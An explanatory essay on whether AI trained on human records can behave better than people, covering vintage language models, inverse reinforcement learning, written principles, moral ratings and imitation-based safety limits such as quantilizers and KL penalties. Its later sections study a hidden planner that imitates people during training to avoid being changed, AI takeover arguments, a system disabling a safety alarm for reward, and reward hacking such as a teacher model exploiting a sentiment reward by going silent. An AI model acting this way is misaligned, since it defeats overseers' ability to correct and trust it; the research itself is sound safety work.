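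The vote is also weighted by how much each person writes. Suppose 5% of a forum's users hold some hateful view, and each writes 30 times as much about the subject as each of the other users. They produce 61% of the text, so a model trained on it and sampled at a temperature near zero would express their view every time, although 95% of users reject it.

Averaging does help with ordinary lapses. If someone keeps their temper on nine evenings out of ten, a machine that always did what they usually do would keep it on all ten. So even a machine that only imitates people can behave better than they do in situations where most people know what is right and usually do it.

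### Machines that have read only old books

A prejudice is hard to notice when everyone around you shares it. The prejudices of 1913 are easier to see now, so language models trained only on old text are a useful test of what a machine learns from people who think well of their own society.

In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth of the University of Zurich explain that they trained one such family of models, Ranke-4B, from scratch because a modern model has already been trained on text about later events, and no prompt can remove that knowledge. They report that models trained only on text from before a cutoff date reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of the period more reliably. The cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946.

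The largest of these models so far is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. According to *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that it can reproduce racist and discriminatory attitudes common at the time, and that its makers chose not to sanitise it. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects that talkie gives bigoted answers and presents them as the voice of 1930. That label is also too precise, because 1930 is only the cutoff, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out, and an answer may draw as much on a book from decades earlier.

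These models seem to pick up the prejudices in the records they learn from, but it is hard to tell how strongly, because modern values can get in too. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page explains that the chat version learned to answer questions from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, and was then trained further with a language model judging its replies. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that this makes the chat version less pure than the base model. If the chat version declines to insult somebody, the refusal may come from a 1920s etiquette book or from the model that judged its replies.

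Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to exclude modern text. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. To turn it into a chatbot, they used only answers made of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Even so, one of its answers showed knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced the leak to library records that date a journal by its first issue, which had let in later volumes. They warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in too, and these are much harder to detect than knowledge of a dated law.

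### Do the dissenters surface?

Old books contain reformers as well as bigots, so a model of the past should contain both. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a relevant test of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. They deliberately included women authors, a memoir by a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in cities such as Bombay, Madras and Peking.

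One question is how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the beginnings of Western education in India. The model has to answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu did in 1922, when he wrote that Indians had led the way and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay. A model that can reproduce only the dominant view of the period would get this wrong.

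GPT-5.6, the best model, scored 71.7 on questions that require a passage from a particular point of view or a line of dialogue for a character. Real answers from the period average 90. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the wrong writer or period, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the description steers the model towards a particular view. The chat version of talkie scored only 32.9. Training a model only on old books apparently doesn't make it good at distinguishing one old author from another on request.

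The base version of talkie did better when the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each answer. It rated the authentic answer most probable on 24.9% of the questions that required a passage, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Neither figure is high, and the test measures how well a model's answers fit a period and a writer, not how often they support reformers.

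The modern models also tended to exaggerate the ways the past differed most from today's norms. Their female characters, for example, could become far too pious. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what Victorian dissenters thought, because the models caricature the Victorians those dissenters argued with.

Even a perfect model of old text would rarely produce the dissenting view unless the prompt called for it. Suppose that 10% of its training text about votes for women was in favour. If a user asked for an opinion, the model's answer would be in favour one time in ten at a temperature of 1, and never at a temperature near zero. If the user asked for an article for a suffragist newspaper, the model's answer would nearly always be in favour.

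Knowing that a view was in the minority doesn't help much either. In the 1830s, minority views in American print included both abolitionism and opposition to vaccination, and how often each appeared would not show which one later generations would admire. By 1913 opposition to slavery was the usual view, so a model trained on text up to that year could condemn slavery just by repeating the usual view in its sources.

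Some dissent never reached print. Active History describes how historians have used colonial ledgers to map the lives of enslaved people, and oral traditions to reconstruct Indigenous histories. Training on published books leaves out what this work recovers. Harvard's digitised library collections supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience, and that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different and very difficult benchmark.

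### Learning what people want from what they do

A machine can treat human behaviour as evidence of what people want, and then pursue that in a better way instead of copying the behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases his proposal for safe AI on this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. If it sees a tired father shout at his children, it might conclude that he wants some quiet and also wants his children to be happy. It could then help him with both without imitating the shouting.

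The technical name for this is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A common assumption is that people usually, but not always, choose what they want:

probability of an action = exp(β × its reward) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the actions available

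Here β measures how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose cashiers hand back forgotten change 80% of the time. With β at 1, the reward for handing it back must exceed the reward for keeping it by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. A machine that maximises this reward hands the change back every time, so it behaves better than the cashiers.

But applied to the landlords, the same method infers a higher reward for refusing people with foreign names than for accepting them, by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. A machine that maximised this reward would refuse them every time. For a single choice like this, maximising the inferred reward has the same effect as setting the temperature near zero, so it also exaggerates shared prejudice.

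The method does better when it draws on different situations. Suppose the landlords readily accept people with foreign names who pay six months' rent in advance. This makes sense if the landlords want reliable rent and believe that foreigners pay late, but not if they want to keep foreigners out. A machine that pursued reliable rent without relying on that false belief would accept people with foreign names without requiring advance rent, and so treat them better than most of the landlords it had learned from.

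Daniel Brown and colleagues showed that a machine can outperform all the people it observes if somebody also ranks their attempts. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), they trained a network on ranked examples of mediocre play in Atari video games. The network gives every moment of play a reward, and training adjusts the rewards so that better-ranked attempts get higher totals. For two attempts A and B, it sets

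probability that B is better = exp(total for B) ÷ (exp(total for A) + exp(total for B))

If a network is shown attempts that cover 100, 200 and 300 metres of a course, ranked from worst to best, it can learn that distance is good. A second program, trained to maximise this learned reward, may then cover 1,000 metres, although nobody showed it how. The method significantly outperformed the demonstrators, direct imitation and the best earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods.

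The same could work for conduct. Suppose three landlords unfairly refuse six, four and two out of ten applicants, and somebody ranks the one with the fewest unfair refusals highest. A machine could learn that unfair refusals are bad and make none. But the improvement depends on the ranking. If somebody ranked the landlords by how few foreign tenants they had, the machine would extrapolate in the opposite direction and refuse everyone with a foreign name.

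Brown and colleagues found that their method tolerates a modest number of mistakes in the ranking, but a prejudice that all the rankers share is harder to tolerate than scattered mistakes. They also replaced the rankings with recordings of a learner gradually improving, and assumed that later attempts were better. That assumption makes sense for somebody learning a video game, but applied to a society it would treat every historical change as progress.

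### The same behaviour, opposite values

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found a deeper problem. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out, an observer has to infer two things at once, namely what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. They write the first as a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a value. They write the second as a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, where

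p(R) = π

Many pairs of p and R give the same π. Here are four for a landlord who refuses people with foreign names unless they pay in advance:

| What the landlord wants | How the landlord chooses | What a machine serving the landlord would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable rent | Sensibly, apart from a false belief that foreigners pay late | Accept anyone likely to pay |
| To do exactly what the landlord already does | Perfectly | Refuse the same people |
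| Unreliable rent | By always picking what seems worst for that aim | Look for tenants who won't pay |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything at all |

The third explanation fits as well as the first, though it looks absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner, −p, as one that treats every reward as its negative. Giving it −R reverses the sign twice, so it produces the same behaviour as p with R. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the machine does could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

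Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The first and third explanations in the table are about equally simple, since adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

The second and fourth explanations are probably simpler than either. Suppose that the shortest program for the landlord's behaviour is a million bits long. A program that states both an aim and a way of choosing also reproduces that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. "Wants to do exactly that" and "wants nothing and acts by habit" add only a line or two to the shortest program, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.

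The sensible explanation has to specify which decisions are mistakes and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want must include many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann make clear that they have argued, but not proved, that the sensible explanation is longer, though the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on this.

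### What would choose between them

The machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply them. The formula with β includes the assumption that people are more likely to choose what they want, which rules out the landlord who hopes for unpaid rent. But it treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that people keep making looks like a preference. Some researchers therefore add biases such as planning only a few steps ahead. Others start from random mistakes and let the machine adjust its model of how people choose. A ranking of the kind Brown and colleagues used is also a normative assumption, about which behaviour is better.

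Looking inside the person could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She can fold, or call and go to a showdown. She may call to win money, because her cards will probably beat his. Or she may call to flatter Bob by letting him win, because his confidence suggests he holds the one hand that beats hers. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we'd still have to assume we had correctly understood what each part of the procedure stood for.

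People work out each other's wishes every day and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people already share normative assumptions. A language model has plenty of material for learning those assumptions, because it has read countless descriptions of people regretting what they did, apologising for it or explaining that they had been drunk. This makes the landlord who wants unpaid rent much less of a practical worry than the proof suggests. However, a developer still has to decide to treat an apology as evidence of a mistake, because an apology is just more behaviour, and people also apologise for things they would do again.

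People lack shared assumptions on the questions where a moral ceiling matters most. Most people agree that somebody who walks into a glass door has made a mistake, but they don't all agree on whether a landlord who refuses foreigners has a mistaken belief or a preference that the machine should respect. It might help to show landlords that foreign tenants pay on time and see who changes their mind. But some would keep refusing, and a machine that serves people's preferences has no reason to stop them unless its designers give it one. Russell accepts something like this when he suggests that designers may have to ignore a wish to see other people suffer.

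### Does "is" ever lead to "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as a case of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the 18th century. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. If every landlord in the records refuses foreigners, it doesn't follow that landlords should, and even unanimous condemnation by the authors in the records would only show what those authors thought.

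So a machine can't derive morality from its training data by logic alone. It also needs a value judgement, whether from a developer, a user or a set of instructions. A person who has read the same books can't derive morality from them by logic alone either, yet people have improved on the morals of their time. Hume's argument therefore doesn't show that human data limits machines in a way that it doesn't limit people.

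Human records contain much that could help a machine behave better than the people it learned from. People write down ideals that they don't live up to, and they criticise each other for falling short. In 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in New York State what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. The holiday celebrates a declaration that all men are created equal, and Douglass used that principle to criticise the country that had proclaimed it. A machine that learned about both the declaration and the practice of slavery could detect the same conflict. It would still need a reason to resolve it in favour of equality, because a slaveholder could also remove the conflict by giving up the ideal.

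The philosopher John Rawls described a way to handle such conflicts, called reflective equilibrium. We compare our general principles with our judgments about particular cases and revise whichever we trust less, until the two agree. This reasonably describes what reformers persuade people to do. Armstrong and Mindermann object that such proposals are too vague to give a machine a definite answer, and that philosophers still dispute them.

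Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version for machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would serve those wishes instead of people's present ones, and would act only where those wishes agree. The landlord who knew how reliably foreigners pay would presumably accept them. One who simply hated foreigners might wish to be free of that hatred, and the extrapolation would then remove it.

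This approach is appealing because it doesn't limit the machine to the morals of any particular year. If someone had run it in 1800, the result might have been that slavery was wrong, because many people's support for slavery rested on false beliefs about the enslaved. But nobody knows how to carry it out. The machine would first have to work out what people wish they were like, which brings back the problem of inferring wishes from behaviour. People may also disagree more after longer reflection, or reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first. Choosing which changes count as improvements is itself a moral decision.

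### Writing the principles down

AI companies use a simpler method, in which people write down the standard. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. They trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had a model choose the better of two answers according to similar principles and trained on those choices too.

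Written principles supply the missing "ought" directly, and people can write down better standards than they follow. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A machine that followed that declaration would have behaved better than several of the governments that voted for it at the United Nations in 1948, when Britain and France ruled large empires and much of the United States had racial segregation by law.

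Written principles have two weaknesses here. A model may recite a principle without following it, like the AI clerk that still professed its charter after a few examples had taught it to put profit first. A model also has to interpret the words, and it learned their meaning from the same records. Most people who wrote about equality in 1850 did not think it required votes for women. A model trained on their books and told to treat everybody equally might exclude women while following the instruction as it understood it. Today's models presumably have similar blind spots, and their developers may share them.

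### Answers that people rate highly

Several studies appear to show that language models already reason about morality better than people do. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were or weren't wrong. The raters didn't know that some explanations came from people and others from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked them to identify the source of each explanation, they did better than chance. The researchers, quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, suggest this may be because GPT-4's explanations seemed too good.

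The human answers were not very strong competition for the model. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), points out that they came from university undergraduates and that the study used only ten pairs. It attributes the model's advantage to style. A fluent, well-organised paragraph can seem wiser than a student's hasty one even if both reach the same verdict.

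*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. Careless human writing is a less likely explanation here, since Appiah writes for a living. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, advises scepticism about such results because the dilemmas are so difficult.

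Ratings also depend on who people think is speaking. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred GPT-4's advice on 27% of dilemmas at first and on 47% once its quality was evident. The figure was 53.7% when the researchers didn't disclose the source, although hiding the source doesn't make the advice more ethical.

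High ratings show that a model can express moral views that people today find convincing. That is useful in an adviser, but ratings can't show that the model has surpassed human moral judgement, because the raters are limited by that judgement too. A panel of readers in 1850 might well have marked down an answer that called for racial equality and praised one that recommended kindness to servants. If 60% of raters share a prejudice, training on their ratings can strengthen it in the model's answers, just as a low sampling temperature does.

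Ratings of single answers also don't show whether a model is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported in 2023 that the chatbot's advice affected people's judgments even though it gave conflicting advice on the same issue. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between versions towards producing the best total outcome at the expense of individual rights, a change its users had not asked for. GPT-4o, which raters preferred to Appiah, was also among the models that showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people did.

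Above all, the raters judged only what the models wrote about right and wrong, and a model that writes well about honesty may still act dishonestly. To test whether a model treats tenants fairly, a housing charity could give it 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often it accepts one and refuses the other. The charity could repeat the test with instructions that reward the model for pleasing a prejudiced landlord. These tests would measure conduct, but the charity would first have to decide that a foreign name is no reason to refuse somebody a home.

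## Should machines be kept within the range of human behaviour for safety?

Limiting a machine to humanlike behaviour might restrict what it can do, but it might also make it safer. Human misconduct is familiar, and societies have laws, locks and auditors to deal with it. A machine that pursues a reward may do something no person would have tried. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose keeping a machine's behaviour close to what humans would do.

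In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the simplest version of this idea, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it won't hatch an elaborate plot to take over the world unless you would. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

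### Would an imitator take over the world?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept everyone's death. An AI that took control and accepted everyone's death would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. The argument doesn't cover lesser harms, such as the insults that a perfect imitator would copy from the comment section with 3% abuse.

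The paper mostly consists of replies to six arguments that an imitator could be dangerous anyway. Several of these depend on part of the network pursuing a goal of its own. One is that a network needs some ability to plan in order to predict a person who is planning something, and that this ability might lead it to seize power. Cohen and Hutter reply that a network doesn't carry out a plan by working it out. For example, it doesn't order any computers when it predicts how a manager would order 1,000.

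A subtler worry is that a planner hidden in the network could imitate people perfectly during training, to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goal afterwards. During training, another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the planner's only useful job would be to approve the answer. Cohen and Hutter say that this job takes no intelligence. They expect training to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

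They also consider the worry that an imitator might learn to plan perfectly, rather than as a person would, because perfect planning is a simpler idea. They answer that the records contradict perfect planning, because nobody in them has ever taken over the world to make sure a task got finished. This answer is convincing for an ideal learner that weighs every explanation against all the data, but real networks learn in stages. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the shortcuts and restraints of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

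Cohen and Hutter's argument is strong for a system that only imitates people, but it doesn't apply directly to today's assistants, which also learn from rewards.

### Power that no one has had

An obvious objection is that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could. The records include many people who seized as much power as they could get, but nobody who had the means to rule everyone and declined. They are therefore a poor guide to what an AI that imitates people would do with those means.

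Defenders of imitation can reply that most people lose interest in taking risks for more money once they have enough, and that hardly anyone would want to be left with no one to praise them. They can add that there would be many imitators, which would gain power gradually and hold each other back. But the last reply depends on imitators being weak or evenly matched, which would also protect us from machines with bad motives, so it doesn't show that human motives are safe.

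Great power is only one of the situations that the records cover badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that people are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that their imitations would be too. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording households of people working at a computer, training a system to imitate them, and running many fast copies to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. This would put the copies in such circumstances, and a critic asks whether those that manage other copies might develop ambitions to reshape the world, or panic when they realise what they are.

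The proposer replies that if the people in the training data are "well-adjusted humans", strange experiences shouldn't end with everyone dead. The system could also hand control back to the real people whenever it was unsure what they would do. That would help with single decisions, but the copies would run much faster than the real people, who couldn't read everything the copies had seen and might have to decide without knowing how the situation arose.

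### Copying the wrong part

Christiano himself objects that a machine usually can't imitate a person exactly, and that its closest imitation may be a bad one. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that always does so never matches the person. A robot that always knocks them over matches the person 5% of the time, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot to the person is ln(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks them slowly, the divergence is infinite. By both measures, the best imitator knocks the blocks over every time, even though we want the robot to stack them slowly.

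A machine kept within the range of human behaviour could still be unsafe if it copies what people do without having the information they act on. For example, a doctor examines a patient before giving a confident diagnosis, but a chatbot can copy that confidence without being able to examine anyone.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a remedy in which the person adapts their behaviour so that the machine can copy it. In Christiano's example, a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. A program that tries to distinguish the human's play from the machine's can use the stars to do so. The player then stops collecting them and looks for a way to score well that the machine can copy. Similarly, the person with the blocks could stack them slowly. Christiano adds that the demonstrators could use AI tools themselves, so the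 machine might learn to do much more than an unaided person can.

The remaining problem is that learning to imitate someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that developers could therefore build a dangerous reward-seeking system before anyone builds an imitator accurate enough to be safe.

### A billion decisions a day

Suppose careful people do something seriously harmful in one of every million decisions. Someone who makes 100 decisions a day would do it about once every 27 years. A machine that imitates them perfectly and makes a billion decisions a day would do it 1,000 times a day.

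This isn't necessarily worse than leaving the decisions to people. Ten million people making 100 decisions each a day would also do harm 1,000 times. But if the machine's decisions are made on top of people's rather than in place of them, its harm is added to theirs. A trick that makes one copy of a model misbehave will also probably work on every other copy, whereas people have different weaknesses.

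Some harms are catastrophic even if they happen only once. If each decision has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing such a harm, a billion decisions a day add up to a 0.1% chance per day and a 31% chance over a year. A safety limit that copies human error rates may therefore be adequate for a machine that answers letters in one office but far too weak for one that works everywhere.

A low sampling temperature would not remove a vice that is the most likely response to a rare situation. If most people would panic on discovering that they were simulated, a copy sampled at a temperature near zero would panic every time.

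### Choosing from the best 1%

A pure imitator also does no better than the people it copies, unless something selects their better actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a quantilizer, which ranks human-like actions by how well they serve a goal and picks one at random from the best fraction, q, instead of searching for the most extreme action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with such a search using a machine whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if this causes a crash.

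Suppose there are a million plans of the kind people would make, and one of them would crash the market. A machine that always picks the most profitable plan will pick that one if it ranks first. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so its chance of picking the harmful one is at most one in 10,000.

The general result takes two steps. Let h(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q:

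P(a) ≤ h(a) ÷ q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, which can't be negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from people ÷ q

So a harm with a probability of one in a million for people has a probability of at most one in 10,000 when q is 0.01. The method's great advantage over a list of prohibitions is that nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, whereas a determined search for an extreme apple might turn up the rotten one.

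The bound covers a single choice. Suppose a harm occurs only when two choices in a row both come from the best eighth. People choosing independently would do this once in 64 times. A quantilizer that picks from the best eighth each time would always do it, making the harm 64 times as likely rather than eight. With q at 0.01, three linked choices could raise the probability of a harm by a factor of a million. A designer can avoid this by having the system choose a whole plan at once, but then the individual steps will on average be much less impressive.

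### Whose behaviour sets the limit?

The bound multiplies whatever harm is already in the human baseline, so it matters a great deal whose behaviour the baseline contains. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. The following table shows the highest probability of harm that the bound allows for three different baselines:

| Baseline | Harm in the baseline | Best 10% | Best 1% | Best 0.1% |
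|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully chosen people | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All recorded conduct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No limit |
| The comment section | 3 in 100 | 3 in 10 | No limit | No limit |

The first two harm rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If a harm's rate in the baseline is higher than q, the bound allows the harm to happen every time. If the system ranks replies in the comment section by attention and abusive replies attract the most, the best 1% could all be abusive. The system would then post only abusive replies while staying within the range of recorded human behaviour.

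A system built for safety should take as its standard the conduct of people chosen for being careful, in situations like those it will face. It shouldn't use all recorded conduct, because the records include massacres, frauds and torture. Whoever chooses the people will bring their own values to the choice. If a town chose its landlords as examples of careful people, and they were prejudiced against people with foreign names, the system would learn that prejudice.

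Developers would also have much less data on a few careful people than on everyone. They might start with a base model trained on everything and teach it to imitate the careful people. But if this model had a one-in-10,000 chance of slipping into a bad persona, and that persona did harm a tenth of the time, this would add a risk of one in 100,000. The added risk is ten times the careful people's own rate of harm, and the quantilizer can multiply it like any other risk.

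A simulator of society needs the opposite baseline, which is another reason to keep it separate from any system that acts in the world.

### A penalty for drifting

Developers don't usually build quantilizers, but they do use a related limit in post-training. Reward training alone tends to exploit errors in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical account of these methods, explains that developers therefore usually have the software maximise

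average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

The reference is an earlier version of the model, often one trained on examples of good answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model to the reference, and β sets how strongly training penalises that divergence.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is equivalent to updating a belief on evidence, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

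reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a company rewards replies for attracting attention, giving 1 point to an abusive reply and 0 to a civil one, and 3% of the reference's replies are abusive. With β at 0.5, the odds of abuse rise by a factor of e² (7.4), and 19% of replies are abusive. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰ (about 22,000), and 99.9% of replies are abusive.

In a single reply, a habit can add at most the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference to the model's drift. If that probability is 3% for abuse, a model that was always abusive would drift by ln(1 ÷ 0.03), or 3.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Always doing something with a probability of one in a million would produce a drift of 13.8 nats. The penalty therefore protects fairly well against behaviour that the reference almost never shows, but badly against common vices.

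The KL penalty is still a much better safeguard than total variation distance, the measure Simile uses to compare simulated and real people. A limit of 0.15 on that distance would let a system shift 15% of its behaviour to an act that no human has committed. A finite KL limit rules out such an act if the reference gives it zero probability.

### What a strong optimiser could exploit

A reference model that has learned from people rarely gives anything zero probability. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this could make the penalty for departing from it unreliable for an advanced AI.

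Suppose that careful people would never disable a safety alarm in some new situation. A good imitator with no data on that situation would still give the act a small probability, so it would hardly ever disable the alarm. But if disabling the alarm brings a high reward, a system trained to maximise reward, with a penalty for departing from the imitator, can do it every time and incur only a modest penalty. By the measure used for the penalty, its behaviour would be close to the imitator's but infinitely far from that of the people, because they would never disable the alarm.

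This explains how Cohen and Hutter can trust an imitator but distrust a reward-seeking system that is kept close to one. The imitator's small errors stay rare, but the reward-seeking system searches for them.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours those with short programs. For each explanation, a second one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second explanation starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Evidence from before the event can't change that ratio, because both explanations have made identical predictions. A system that waits for the event can therefore adopt the reward-maximising behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

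More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events without precedent, but new unprecedented events keep occurring. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a system to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while ordinary Mixtral wrote the student's. Another program gave each student reply a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The researchers gave the teacher a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation for drifting from ordinary Mixtral, rather than a fixed penalty.

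The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. By then silence was the pattern of the conversation, and continuing it used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

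A budget of 10 nats is enough for the system to always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the system had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral's model of them, as the researchers' argument predicts. GPT-3.5 rated the ordinary Mixtral teacher's conversations better than the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

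In longer conversations with the same total drift budget, silence was at least as common, although the average drift per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total drift. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty on each token as the mainstream method.

A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and the reward was crude. The researchers accept that Mixtral and their training were too weak to produce the failure their theorem describes. The experiment still shows that a fairly tight limit on drift can allow behaviour that hardly any human would choose.

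### Asking when in doubt

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their proposed imitator uses several plausible models of how a careful person behaves, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three equally plausible models give an act probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, an ordinary imitator would average them to 0.7%, while the cautious one would give the act a probability of zero.

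If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the real person does, so staying close to the imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The imitator's probabilities for acts can add up to less than one, and it uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. It asks less often over time.

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently. A system this limited might also be less capable, although the researchers think it could still be "decently-superhuman". It would need careful people standing by, and if those people share a vice, it could copy the vice without prompting them first.

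### Later tests

Later experiments have tested ways to limit drift, but not the theorem about strong optimisers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the usual KL penalty with a method that steers training towards regions where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward. The method favours these regions because the reward tends to be more accurate there. It did better than the KL penalty across a range of tasks, and kept models from tricking the language model that graded their mathematics.

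*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of a model's parameter changes shifted much more in training runs where the model learned to cheat than in clean runs. Restricting the changes to directions taken from clean training delayed the cheating. This supports the idea that drift matters, but developers would want a safety limit to do more than delay cheating.

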